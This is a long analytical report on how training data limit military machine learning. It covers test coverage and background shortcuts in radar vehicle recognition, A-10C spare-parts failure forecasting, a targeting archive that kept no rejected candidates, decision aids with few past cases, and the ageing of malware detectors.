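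The total exaggerates the task in some ways. A network can interpolate, so it may recognise a vehicle at 42° after training on images at 40° and 45°. Some factors may also make little difference. If aspect angles 15° apart were close enough and the three radar modes gave interchangeable images, the total would drop to 230,400. But the illustration leaves out turret position and damage. If every vehicle had a turret with 12 positions, the original total would rise to nearly 25 million.

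Software testers reduce such numbers with pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different factors to occur together in at least one test. For radar images, this means every vehicle must appear at every aspect angle, every background with every level of concealment, and so on. Each image shows one vehicle at one aspect angle, so pairwise coverage requires at least 20 × 72 = 1,440 images, compared with more than two million for full coverage. The same images can also cover the pairs among the other factors, because each image has values for all seven.

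Pairwise coverage is enough if no failure requires more than two factors. Suppose netting confuses the classifier only at the steepest depression angle. If an evaluator spreads the values evenly over 1,440 images, about 60 will show a heavily netted vehicle at that angle, enough to reveal the problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software.

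A set of 1,440 images can miss a failure that depends on three factors. Each vehicle appears only once at each aspect angle, so the set shows that view at only one of the six depression angles. It therefore lacks 7,200 of the 8,640 combinations of vehicle, aspect angle and depression angle. If a T-72 seen from directly behind looks like a truck only at a depression angle of 45°, the odds are five to one that the set lacks that view. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 8,640 images, and covering every combination of four takes at least 43,200.

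One image per combination may also be too few because, as Cody and colleagues note, machine learning failures may not be reproducible. If a network mislabels a certain vehicle at a certain aspect angle 30% of the time, a test with one image will miss the problem 70% of the time. Nine images reduce that to 4% if the errors are independent.

Cody and colleagues tested pairwise coverage by training a network on upright handwritten digits and testing it on digits rotated by up to 90°. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and its position on a map in which a second network had placed similar images close together. At a rotation of 45°, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in its training data, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair.

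So new pairs helped identify difficult images, contrary to critics who had argued that coverage has no relation to errors on natural inputs. But the network still got about half of the fully covered images wrong. Between 15° and 90°, accuracy fell from 95% to 17% while the share of pairs that were new stayed between 5% and 10%, so an army that relied on that share would have had little warning. Accuracy tracked another measure, the number of training pairs absent from the rotated images, but that relationship disappeared without the map, the only factor that depended on rotation. Coverage of a list of factors is therefore informative only if the list includes the factor that causes the failure.

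### A larger collection

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. Over six months, drones imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, although only 11 of the types appear in woodland and bare soil. The drones used two frequency bands, four polarisations (combinations of the directions in which the radar's waves vibrate) and four depression angles from 15° to 60°. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The dataset therefore has about 97,000 distinct images, nearly seven times as many as MSTAR.

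Such a plan quickly requires many images. At the sandstone site, 40 vehicles at four depression angles and 12 aspect angles, in two bands and four polarisations, make 15,360 combinations, which is exactly the number of images collected there. Applying the same plan to all 40 vehicles in all five settings, at the 5° spacing the team used in the city, would take 460,800 images, almost five times the size of the collection. It would still omit many military conditions. Most flights took place on dry nights with little wind, the vehicles stood apart from one another, and none had a tank's turret.

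Liu and colleagues compared ten classifiers under familiar and changed conditions. The table shows the overall accuracy of the best classifier in each test and of ConvNeXt, a network designed for photographs. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| From one frequency band to the other | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
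| From one polarisation to the others | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| From a depression angle of 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| From aspect angles of 0–60° to all others | 18,636 | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% | 33.6% |

ConvNeXt had the same number of training images in the polarisation and depression-angle tests, but its accuracy was 40 points lower in the depression-angle test, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. In the illustrative count, an army could probably merge some of the radar modes but not the backgrounds or the widely spaced angles.

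The scores near the top of the table are probably inflated. A random split can put nearly identical images, taken a few degrees apart, in both the training and test sets. The polarisation test may have a similar weakness, because it can include the same vehicle on the same spot in both sets.

More data did help when conditions stayed the same. In a test that combined ATRNet-STAR with MSTAR, accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of training images doubled. Networks trained on ATRNet-STAR were also better at learning to recognize other sets of vehicles and aircraft from five examples of each type, but they improved little on ships.

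More images from the wrong angle helped much less. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on 8,280 images taken at 15°, and Liu and colleagues trained it on 24,361, nearly three times as many. The larger set raised accuracy from 55% to 63% at 30° and from 41% to 45% at 45°, but not at 60°, where accuracy was 22% with the smaller set and 21% with the larger. This comparison is rough because the training procedures and test images were not identical.

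Shaya also varied the training angles while keeping the number of images fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding more angles without adding images did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. When the test angle was 45°, a network trained only at 30° was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for one whose training images were split between 15° and 30°. The experiments could not show how close together the angles need to be, because the collection has none less than 15° apart. The 99% accuracy on MSTAR suggests that a gap of two degrees is harmless, at least for ten vehicles in a field.

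### Learning the background

Some of the high scores come from the ground around the vehicles. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods did well on MSTAR by exploiting ground that appeared in both its training and test images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that images of a vehicle type often have the same background, and cites a network that reached over 40% accuracy after training on the ground alone. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of studies in the field still use MSTAR.

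Shaya repeated this kind of test with a modern network. For MSTAR, Shaya blanked out a central square in every image, leaving only a 16-pixel border with no vehicle in it. The network, trained and tested on these borders, named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR it reached 63%, against 2.5% for guessing. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so the position of the blank square could have been a clue, but a network that saw only the position scored 5%.

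This result is surprising for a collection made in five different settings. The probable reason is that a vehicle parked in one spot while the drone circles it appears against the same ground in many images, and a random split puts some of those images in the training set and some in the test set. If so, moving every vehicle through the same parking spots would help more than adding another setting, without requiring more images.

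The shortcut becomes harmful when the ground changes. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the sandstone and bare soil images and tested it on the city, factory and woodland images. Accuracy was 97% on held-out images from the training sites and 23% at the new ones. When Shaya hid everything except the vehicle and a little ground around it, in both training and testing, accuracy at the new sites was 31%. The distant background therefore accounts for about eight of the 74 points lost. The rest must have other causes, which could include nearby objects that hide the vehicle or overlap it in the image.

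Pre-training on more radar images did not remove the problem. SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched ConvNeXt on complete MSTAR images but scored 79% on the borders alone, compared with ConvNeXt's 73%. At the new sites it scored 17%. Shaya suggests that pre-training may have taught SARATR-X to represent terrain texture well, but did not test this. Shaya's results come from a single-author preprint that used one training procedure for each large network, although repeated runs gave similar figures.

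Changes to the training may help more. *Learning Invariant Representation* proposes showing the network the same vehicle on different ground and penalising any difference between the features it computes. A simpler correction adjusts how brightly the vehicles stand out from the ground, because the network can use that contrast to identify the type. But *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that large networks still overfit to the ground after such a correction.

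### Gaps in a reference library

A military image library usually has different gaps for different vehicles. An army may have recorded its own tanks from every angle and an opponent's newest tank from only one. Shaya simulated this by training networks on 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and on ten other types at only one of those angles, then testing them on the ten types at the angle missing from their training data.

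When the two angles were 45° apart, the networks identified 9% of these images correctly, compared with 22% for networks that had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. Adding correct images of 30 other vehicles had therefore more than halved accuracy on the ten missing ones. Shaya suggests that a network learns to associate a steep view with the vehicles it has seen from there. The networks labelled 89.5% of the images as one of those 30 vehicles. At a gap of 15°, accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%.

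An ordinary acceptance test could easily miss this. At the 45° gap, the networks correctly identified 69% of images of the 30 well-covered vehicles, so an evaluator who tested only those vehicles would conclude that the networks worked fairly well at that angle. A pairwise check would reveal the problem before deployment, because each gap is a missing pair of vehicle and depression angle.

Shaya also proposes a check for use in the field. The angle at which an aircraft took an image is known, so the system can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Unlike the detectors of unfamiliar images discussed earlier, this check doesn't depend on the network's confidence or features.

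Control over the viewing angle may also help explain why developers can describe radar recognition as mature when benchmark scores are so low. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, rates its own radar target recognition at technology readiness level 9, the highest level, and lists a JointSTARS surveillance test aircraft and the F-35 fighter as platforms. That rating means a system has worked in its intended setting, which can cover a much narrower range of conditions than ATRNet-STAR. An air force can choose its flight path and check the angle of every image, but it has no comparable record of whether an opponent's crew has removed the fuel drums or put a net over the tank.

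## Spare parts and targeting records: what peacetime and past data leave out

An air force knows far more about its own aircraft than about an opponent's tanks. Its mechanics log repairs, nobody is trying to mislead them, and many of the same parts break month after month. If better data can make any military forecasts reliable, maintenance forecasts are good candidates. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested this idea for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, using records of the A-10C ground-attack aircraft.

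When a US Air Force flying unit deploys, it takes a readiness spares package, a kit of parts meant to keep the unit self-sufficient for 30 days. Aircraft are grounded if the kit lacks parts they need, but packing surplus parts wastes money. According to an older RAND report, the Air Force spent about $4 billion a year buying and repairing aircraft spares.

### The existing forecast

The Air Force uses the aircraft sustainability model, software that dates from the 1970s, to help fill these kits. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), the software forecasts how many of each part will fail at a base within 30 days and compares this with the stock on the shelf to estimate the shortfall. It then calculates how many aircraft the shortfall would ground and lists the parts to buy that would make the most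 aircraft flyable within a given budget.

The forecast of failures uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Suppose a pump fails once per 500 flying hours and the unit will fly 1,000 hours in 30 days, so the expected number of failures, λ, is 2. The chance of no failures is 14%, and the chance of more than four is 5%. The first spare pump has an 86% chance of being needed, but a fourth has only a 14% chance, because at least four pumps would have to fail. Planners can weigh that 14% chance and the pump's price against the benefit of buying a different part.

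A wrong λ makes the whole list wrong. If the true average were four failures instead of two, a unit with four spare pumps would run short 37% of the time, not 5%. Assuming a constant rate can also mislead. Suppose the average is 0.5 in calm months and 3.5 in dusty ones, and the two are equally common. The overall average is still two, but four spare pumps would be too few in 14% of months.

### What machine learning added

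Zhang and colleagues developed several machine-learning models and compared them with the Air Force's software on historical A-10C data. Researchers can run this kind of test because mechanics logged the failures, so a forecast for a past period can be checked against them. The Air Force's software predicted failures poorly for many parts. The AI model predicted failures better and was much more cost-effective as a result.

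But Zhang and colleagues also found that updating the existing forecast with data brought it "quite close" to the AI model. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from using the records at all, and less from the more complex method. A standard way to update a failure rate is

new rate = (a + failures) / (b + flying hours)

where a and b express the old estimate as if it were a record of its own. A planner who gives the estimate of one failure per 500 hours the weight of 1,000 hours of experience would set a = 2 and b = 1,000. If the fleet then logs 12 failures in 2,000 hours, the new rate is 14 / 3,000, or one per 214 hours, and the forecast for the next 1,000 hours rises from two failures to 4.7. A spreadsheet can do this. Machine learning has more to offer where failures depend on several conditions at once, for instance if it can tell in advance which months will be dusty.

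Both methods need usable records, and getting them was the main practical obstacle. Extracting the records was a complex manual process involving scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and the data then needed considerable cleaning. The databases work well for their intended purposes, but they were not designed for training AI. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Air Force would have to build an automated data pipeline before it could use AI on a large scale, and that until then AI was practical only as a proof of concept.

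As early as 1993, Abell, Carter and colleagues called for a "massive, intensive effort" to clean up the database behind the Air Force's spares requirements, in *Estimating Requirements for Aircraft Recoverable Spares and Depot Repair*. Vasankari's doctoral dissertation, *War Machine Learning* (2026), argues that the data ecosystem is both the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity to advance it. The A-10C study supports that view for peacetime maintenance. The Air Force already owns the records, and making them usable would take money and ordinary software engineering.

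### Peacetime records and rare failures

Even a perfect pipeline would deliver mostly peacetime records, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether kits based on them would be adequate in war. An increase in flying is the easiest difference to handle, because if a part wears out by the hour, three times the hours should produce three times the failures. But tyres wear with landings. Suppose a unit flies 500 two-hour sorties in a peacetime month and 500 six-hour sorties in a wartime one. A forecast based on hours would triple the expected demand for tyres, although the number of landings had not changed. The same method could underestimate demand for parts of the aircraft's gun, because crews may fire far more per flying hour in war. This is concept shift, introduced earlier, because the same number of flying hours now leads to a different number of failures.

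Rare failures are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues write that one of the main limitations of AI for this task is that it cannot estimate truly rare events, and they warn that such events might be more common in war. A short calculation shows why the records contain so little information about them.

Suppose a part has not failed once in 10,000 flying hours. If its true average were m failures per 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−m), which drops to 2.5% at m = 3.7. By the usual convention, 3.7 is the upper end of a 95% range. If the part has failed once, the upper end is 5.6, the value of m at which the chance of one failure or none, e^(−m)(1 + m), is 2.5%. The lower end is 0.025, where the chance of at least one failure, 1 − e^(−m), is 2.5%. The table extends this to larger numbers of failures and converts each range into a forecast for a wartime month of 3,000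 flying hours.

| Failures in 10,000 hours | 95% range for the average per 10,000 hours | Average number expected in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.008 to 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 24 to 36 |

With one recorded failure, the top of the range is 220 times the bottom. At the bottom, a single spare would go unused in more than 99% of deployments, while at the top the unit would need a second spare about half the time. No algorithm can narrow this range from the failure count alone, though one could also use data from similar parts.

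More flying reduces the uncertainty slowly. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 failures, which at one failure per 10,000 hours means a million flying hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would take 33 years to fly that much, and by then the Air Force would probably have modified the part or retired the aircraft.

Dividing the records by location makes it harder to learn from them. Suppose a fleet has logged ten failures in 100,000 hours across ten bases that fly equally often and have the same underlying failure rate. The average is one failure per base, but by chance three or four bases will probably have none, and two or three will have at least two. A program that learned from each base separately could wrongly predict more failures at some bases than at others. Zhang and colleagues warn that splitting failures among depots and bases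 would leave algorithms too little data to learn anything useful. They recommend using AI only to forecast failures and leaving the existing software to decide which parts go from which depot to which base.

For parts that rarely fail, they suggest three changes, which Aerospace & Defense Technology also lists. Developers can penalise forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. If a missing pump costs nine times as much as a surplus one, for example, the cheapest choice is to stock enough for at least 90% of months, which means four pumps when the average is two. Planners can also keep the Poisson forecast for parts where it tends to be too high. Both changes mean buying extra spares, which is sensible for a cheap valve but expensive for a radar. The third suggestion is survival analysis, which predicts the time until a part fails. It also uses data from parts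 that have not failed yet, since a pump still running after 2,000 hours is evidence that such pumps can last that long.

Zhang and colleagues also count regular retraining as an advantage of AI in wartime. Even a few failures can provide useful data. If a part had never failed in 10,000 peacetime hours, the highest plausible peacetime failure rate would produce two failures in the first 700 hours of a war only about 3% of the time. Two such failures would therefore give the Air Force good reason to think the rate had risen. But the unit would already have left with its kit, and the correction would come after the opening days, as it did with Maven's retraining in Ukraine.

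The unit would then depend on resupply. An older thesis, *Sizing Mobility Readiness Spares Packages for Today's Warfighting Units*, proposed smaller kits and a faster supply line, on the grounds that the previous decade's combat had made the assumption of 30 days without resupply outdated. With faster resupply, forecasting errors would do less harm, whatever method produced the forecast. But that decade's wars are weak evidence of how long a unit would wait if an enemy could attack the supply line.

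### Records without the rejected targets

Maintenance forecasts benefit from uneventful flying hours as well as failures, because the Air Force can compare parts that broke with parts that did not. A classifier needs the same kind of contrast, which a military archive cannot provide if it keeps only positive examples.

*Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), published by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), describes such an archive. JINSA sent retired senior US officers to Israel to study the 11-day war of May 2021. They report that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had spent several years collecting billions of pieces of intelligence on Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Machine learning picked out patterns typical of rocket launchers, command posts and other likely targets, and analysts reviewed the results. During the war the IDF generated several hundred new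 targets in days, which JINSA says could previously have taken a year.

According to JINSA, the IDF lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target, because it did not keep records of possible targets that analysts had examined and rejected. JINSA's assessment neither names the system nor gives a source for this claim. But JINSA praises the technology and judges the IDF's operations lawful, so it had little reason to invent a weakness.

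Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 buildings are military sites, and trucks visit 90% of those sites at night. The archive of confirmed targets shows that 90%, but not what share of ordinary buildings also receive trucks at night. If the share is 1%, a program that flags every building with night deliveries flags 900 military sites and 990 ordinary buildings, so 48% of its flags are correct. If the share is 10%, it flags the same 900 sites and 9,900 ordinary buildings, so only 8% are correct. The archive would be identical in both cases, and doubling the number of confirmed targets in it would not help show which share is right.

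This also weakens JINSA's claim that the algorithms became more proficient as more sensor data arrived. They may well have found more sites that resembled known ones, but without rejected cases, the IDF would have struggled to measure how often the resemblance was misleading.

Developers can partly fill the gap by treating randomly chosen buildings as negative examples. Data on such buildings in Gaza should have been plentiful, since RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes near-constant surveillance of the territory. But some of the buildings would be undiscovered military sites, wrongly labeled as negatives, and most of the rest would be easy to classify. Candidates that analysts rejected are more valuable because they looked suspicious enough to examine. A random sample would contain few cases like a bakery that gets deliveries at 3 a.m.

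Keeping the rejections from now on would cost very little. If analysts reject 40 candidates a day and save each one with a reason, they create 14,600 difficult negative examples a year, without the six months of drone flights that the ATRNet-STAR radar collection needed. The labels would still be opinions and only as reliable as the review, because an analyst can reject a real target or approve a false one. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that people closely supervised two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, until the policy changed in October 2023. One person quoted in the reports said, "We didn't go through them one by one". If nobody reviews the candidates individually, there are no reliable rejections to save.

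### Aids for command decisions

Commanders would also like forecasts of whether a plan will succeed or what an enemy will do next, but there are few past cases of any kind to learn from. CSET gives the example of uprisings, which number in the hundreds at most, even though news reports and social media posts are plentiful. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, which has orders of magnitude more examples. Weather also follows fairly well-understood physical laws, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead.

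Testing many possible indicators against a small number of outcomes makes coincidences likely. Suppose researchers test 10,000 indicators against 200 uprisings, using a test that wrongly accepts 5% of useless indicators. Even if none had a real connection with uprisings, about 500 would pass.

Past wars also differ greatly from one another, which makes the shortage harder to fix. Suppose a commander has a list of 200 campaigns but wants only those fought in cities, in winter and with drones. If each condition halves the list, 25 remain. If the attacker won 20 of them, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% range of 59% to 93%. Adding older campaigns would narrow the range but bring in wars without drones. Even the wide range assumes that the next campaign will resemble the 25, and having plenty of data does not guarantee that. CSET points out that successful models of shopping, traffic and supply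 chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

No amount of data would remove all of the uncertainty. CSET compares the problem to tossing a fair coin, where thousands of tosses can show that heads comes up half the time but not how the next toss will land. An enemy's next move is even harder to predict, because the enemy hides rare and valuable capabilities and can change plans. When observations are this scarce, CSET considers AI less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. Simulated battles can add examples, but CSET expects them to help much less with human decisions than with missiles or ships, whose mechanics engineers can test.

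Armed forces have nonetheless used imperfect models for decades. CSET reports that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated, but people still find them useful for structuring decisions and challenging assumptions. Much depends on how a decision aid presents its results. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version gives the commander a reason to ask whether that means nine cases out of ten or 900 out of 1,000.

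Large language models can propose courses of action without a table of past battles, because they learn from general text, including military history. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines an experimental system based on such a model, COA-GPT, and sees unprecedented opportunities to generate several options and reduce the load on staff. A commander can use these options without believing that the system can predict which one will win. But checking a claim that one option has a 70% chance of success would require many comparable operations with known results, and a more capable model doesn't fix the shortage of such records.

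The usual reply to the argument from past wars is that most military work consists of smaller tasks that people repeat often. A war provides only one example of which side wins, but it can include millions of flying hours, radio messages and truck journeys, so the same archive can be far too small for one question and ample for another. *AI Would Have Failed to Protect Mosul*, published by the American think tank CEPA, similarly argues that AI can help in familiar and predictable combat situations, and improves with longer exposure to a problem, but struggles with new ones. CSET also has more confidence in tools built for narrow, well-defined tasks.

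The reply answers the objection that there are too few examples, but it is weaker against the objection that wars differ, because a million records from one war share the same climate, enemy and supply lines. Forecasting pump failures is about as narrow and repetitive as military tasks get, yet Zhang and colleagues could not say whether peacetime records would be good enough for war. A narrow task is safer if the process behind it stays the same when fighting starts. One of CSET's examples is a tool that uses an image to identify a sniper's blind spots. Lines of sight follow the same geometry in peace and war, so the tool mainly needs an image taken after the most recent damage to buildings.

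## Malware detection: data that goes out of date

Attackers keep rewriting malicious software, or malware, to get past detectors. Researchers have collected millions of these programs and recorded roughly when each one appeared, so cyber defence is a good field for measuring how quickly training data lose their value.

The detectors in this section are classifiers. Most of them score how likely a file is to be malicious, using features they can read without running it, such as its size, the functions it calls or the permissions it requests. Intrusion detection applies the same method to records of network traffic. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied both tasks for the Air Force in *Distributional Shift in Cybersecurity Datasets*, part of the same RAND series as the A-10C spare parts study. They found distribution shift in standard datasets for both tasks and concluded that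 it can significantly limit AI performance.

### Estimating a shelf life

Steier and colleagues recommend a segmentation test for any AI-based security system. The evaluator divides the data into periods by date, trains a model on an early period and tests it on each later one. If nothing relevant has changed, the scores vary only by chance. If they fall, the evaluator can use the rate of decline, called the data decay rate, to estimate the system's shelf life, which is how long it will stay accurate enough to use before it needs complete retraining.

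Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware when new and 76% a year later. If it loses the same proportion of its performance each month, then

share caught after t months = 95% × e^(−kt)

and k = ln(95/76) / 12, or about 0.0186 per month. If the army will accept nothing below 85%, the shelf life is ln(95/85) / 0.0186, or about six months. The steady decline is an assumption, however. An attacker who releases a new kind of malware can cut the detection rate in a week, so a careful evaluator would repeat the test from several starting dates and plan for the shortest result.

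The segmentation test requires correct labels for the later files, which can take time to get. Steier and colleagues also recommend statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needs no labels. It compares two sets of data, such as last year's files and this year's, on one feature at a time. For file size, the evaluator calculates what share of each year's files are no larger than a given size, and repeats this for every size. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-checking tool, defines the test statistic as the largest gap between the two shares:

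D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 40% of last year's files and 65% of this year's are no larger than one megabyte, D is at least 0.25. With 1,000 files from each year, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so a D of 0.25 is strong evidence of a shift.

With a million files from each year, that threshold drops to about 0.002, and the test will detect differences too small to affect the detector. Testing many features also causes false alarms. A common format for Windows files has 2,381 features, so a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 119 of them even if nothing had changed. DataEval describes corrections for this, but none of them lets the test detect concept shift, such as when attackers start using a legitimate remote-control program. The test is therefore better for prompting a check of the detector on newly labelled files than for replacing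 that check.

### How random splits inflate scores

A developer who tests a detector on a random 10% of an archive will not see this ageing. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family first appeared in 2016 and a developer randomly splits an archive from 2014 to 2018, some members will probably be in the training set and others in the test set. The detector can then recognise the test files by their resemblance to training files that a detector built in 2015 could not have learned from.

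Kan and colleagues call this temporal bias, and also criticise researchers for using unrealistic proportions of malware in tests. Estimates of the malicious share of Android apps range from about 6% to 16%, but in some tests half the apps are malicious. As with the missile launchers and decoys, changing the proportion alone changes the share of alarms that are correct.

To measure the combined effect, Kan and colleagues assembled 259,230 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. With the biases removed, the performance of well-known detectors was up to 50% lower. The decline was smaller for Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figure may not apply elsewhere.

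Network data can show an even larger difference. In *Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction*, researchers reran an earlier study of intrusion detection and changed only how they split the data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks caught. One detector's score, averaged over attacks and normal traffic, fell from 87% with a random split to 58% when all the test data came later than the training data. A version with more features, which also had to name the type of attack, fell from 93% to 14%. But nearly 46% of the later records were types of attack missing from the training data, so the 14% reflects new kinds of attack as well as changes in old ones.

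### Twelve years of Android apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decline for much longer. Their dataset contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and about 37% are malicious. They trained four common types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to measure initial performance. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and had the highest F1 score of the four in the initial test.

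| Test period | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.5% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 59.5% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 47.2% |

The false alarm rate fell by half while the detector missed more and more malware. Its users could have thought it was improving, since it interrupted them less often. They would have learned of the missed malware only by finding it some other way.

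These results also make it harder to trust a single decay rate. If the detector had kept declining as fast as it did at first, it would have caught little more than a tenth of the malware from 2018 to 2025, but it caught 36%. The share of malware it missed in 2016–17 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across years and repeated runs. If the runs for each year gave similar results, the detector missed roughly 20% in one year and 80% in the other.

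Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older collection, API Graph. A LightGBM detector trained on apps from 2012 missed 22% of the malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018. Its miss rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so a shelf life estimated from the first two years would have been a poor guide to the next four.

Both research teams may have made the task easier than it is in practice. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps with one to three flags, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

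### Retraining on a growing archive

The obvious remedy is to retrain as new examples arrive. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compares several ways to do this, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven types of classifier. Some classifiers were trained on the permissions and other requests that apps declare, and others on how often each app made various system calls (requests to the operating system) while running.

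The researchers also simulated an attacker. They used a simpler model to choose which declared features to change, changed about five of the 166 in each app, and tested whether this also fooled the real classifiers. These are the average results for apps run on real phones.

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy, system calls | Accuracy, declared features | Accuracy, declared features under attack |
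|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, never updated | 3,747 | 78.2% | 86.1% | 59.6% |
| All years so far | 25,386 | 69.3% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Sample from all years so far | 3,747 | 65.1% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| Last three years | 12,646 | 68.8% | 86.0% | 53.0% |

For declared features, training on nearly seven times as many examples raised ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points. Retraining did more to reduce the effect of ageing on accuracy under attack. Without updates, accuracy under attack was 9.6 points lower on later apps than on apps from the training year. With the full archive, it was only 1.4 points lower. But the attack still worked, and even the best version was only 64% accurate under attack.

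For system calls, the retrained classifiers did worse than those trained on one year of data. Training on the full archive was also barely better than training on its last three years, which had half as many examples. On data from emulators instead of phones, the last three years had about a third of the examples, but classifiers trained on them scored 63.4%, against 60.5% for the full archive. The older examples may have trained the classifiers on app behavior that had since changed.

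The result for system calls needs confirmation, because the researchers also report that retraining on the full archive consistently raised median accuracy. Both findings could be true if a few classifiers did very badly and pulled down the average. The attack results are also limited, because the researchers changed lists of features without building the modified apps. Some of those changes might stop a real app from working.

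Training on only the most recent three years of data gave the worst result under attack, although accuracy on unmodified apps was almost the same as with the other training sets. A developer who discards old data to save storage could therefore make the detector easier to fool without noticing in an ordinary test. Discarding old examples could also let an attacker reuse old malware.

### When new examples made detection worse

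In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a new kind of example to a detector's training data. They trained Windows malware detectors on two public collections, EMBER and BODMAS, which together have more than 900,000 labelled files. They then trained new versions that also used ERMDS, a collection of about 107,000 files. According to Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026), ERMDS was built specifically to challenge detectors with obfuscated files, whose code has been disguised, for example by compressing or encrypting it.

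The table shows how much malware one LightGBM detector caught when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless files.

| Test files | Without ERMDS in training | With ERMDS in training |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collections | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM: threats found in use in 2022 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO: tools for simulated attacks | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M: files from 2017–19 | 35.5% | 6.0% |
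| ERMDS: obfuscated files from 2022 | 9.4% | – |

The original detector caught under a tenth of the malware in ERMDS, so its training data clearly lacked examples of this kind. Adding ERMDS to the training data presumably fixed much of this, since the new version caught 96.9% on a test that included some of those examples. But on SOREL-20M, the largest collection, the detection rate fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. Other types of model did better on SOREL-20M, though adding ERMDS lowered their detection rates too. The best result was 54.6% without ERMDS and 25.4% with it.

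Vieira and colleagues suggest that the obfuscated files changed the distribution of features and made files within each class less alike, leaving less separation between malicious and harmless files. In the radar experiment described earlier, adding correct images of 30 vehicles similarly reduced accuracy on ten others. The new examples were accurate in both cases, but they changed what the model learned about other files or vehicles. Testing the malware detector only on the newly added kind of file would have missed the harm.

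Age cannot explain the low scores on SOREL-20M. Its files date from roughly the same years as the training data, and the detector caught nearly all the malware in TRITIUM, whose files are newer. The collections may differ in where their files came from and how their makers selected them. A segmentation test within one collection can't reveal such differences, so an army would also need to test its detector on files from its own networks.

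### How much of an archive stays useful

Steier and colleagues point out that if data must be recent to be useful, there is less to train on, which limits how well the system can perform. A simple model shows how strict this limit can be. Suppose an organisation labels r examples a month, and each example loses value at a constant rate k. After T months, the archive is worth as much as

(r / k) × (1 − e^(−kT))

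new examples. However long the organisation keeps collecting, this cannot exceed r / k. The table assumes 1,000 examples a month, each of which loses half its value every six months.

| Time spent collecting | Examples in the archive | Equivalent number of new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12,000 | 6,492 |
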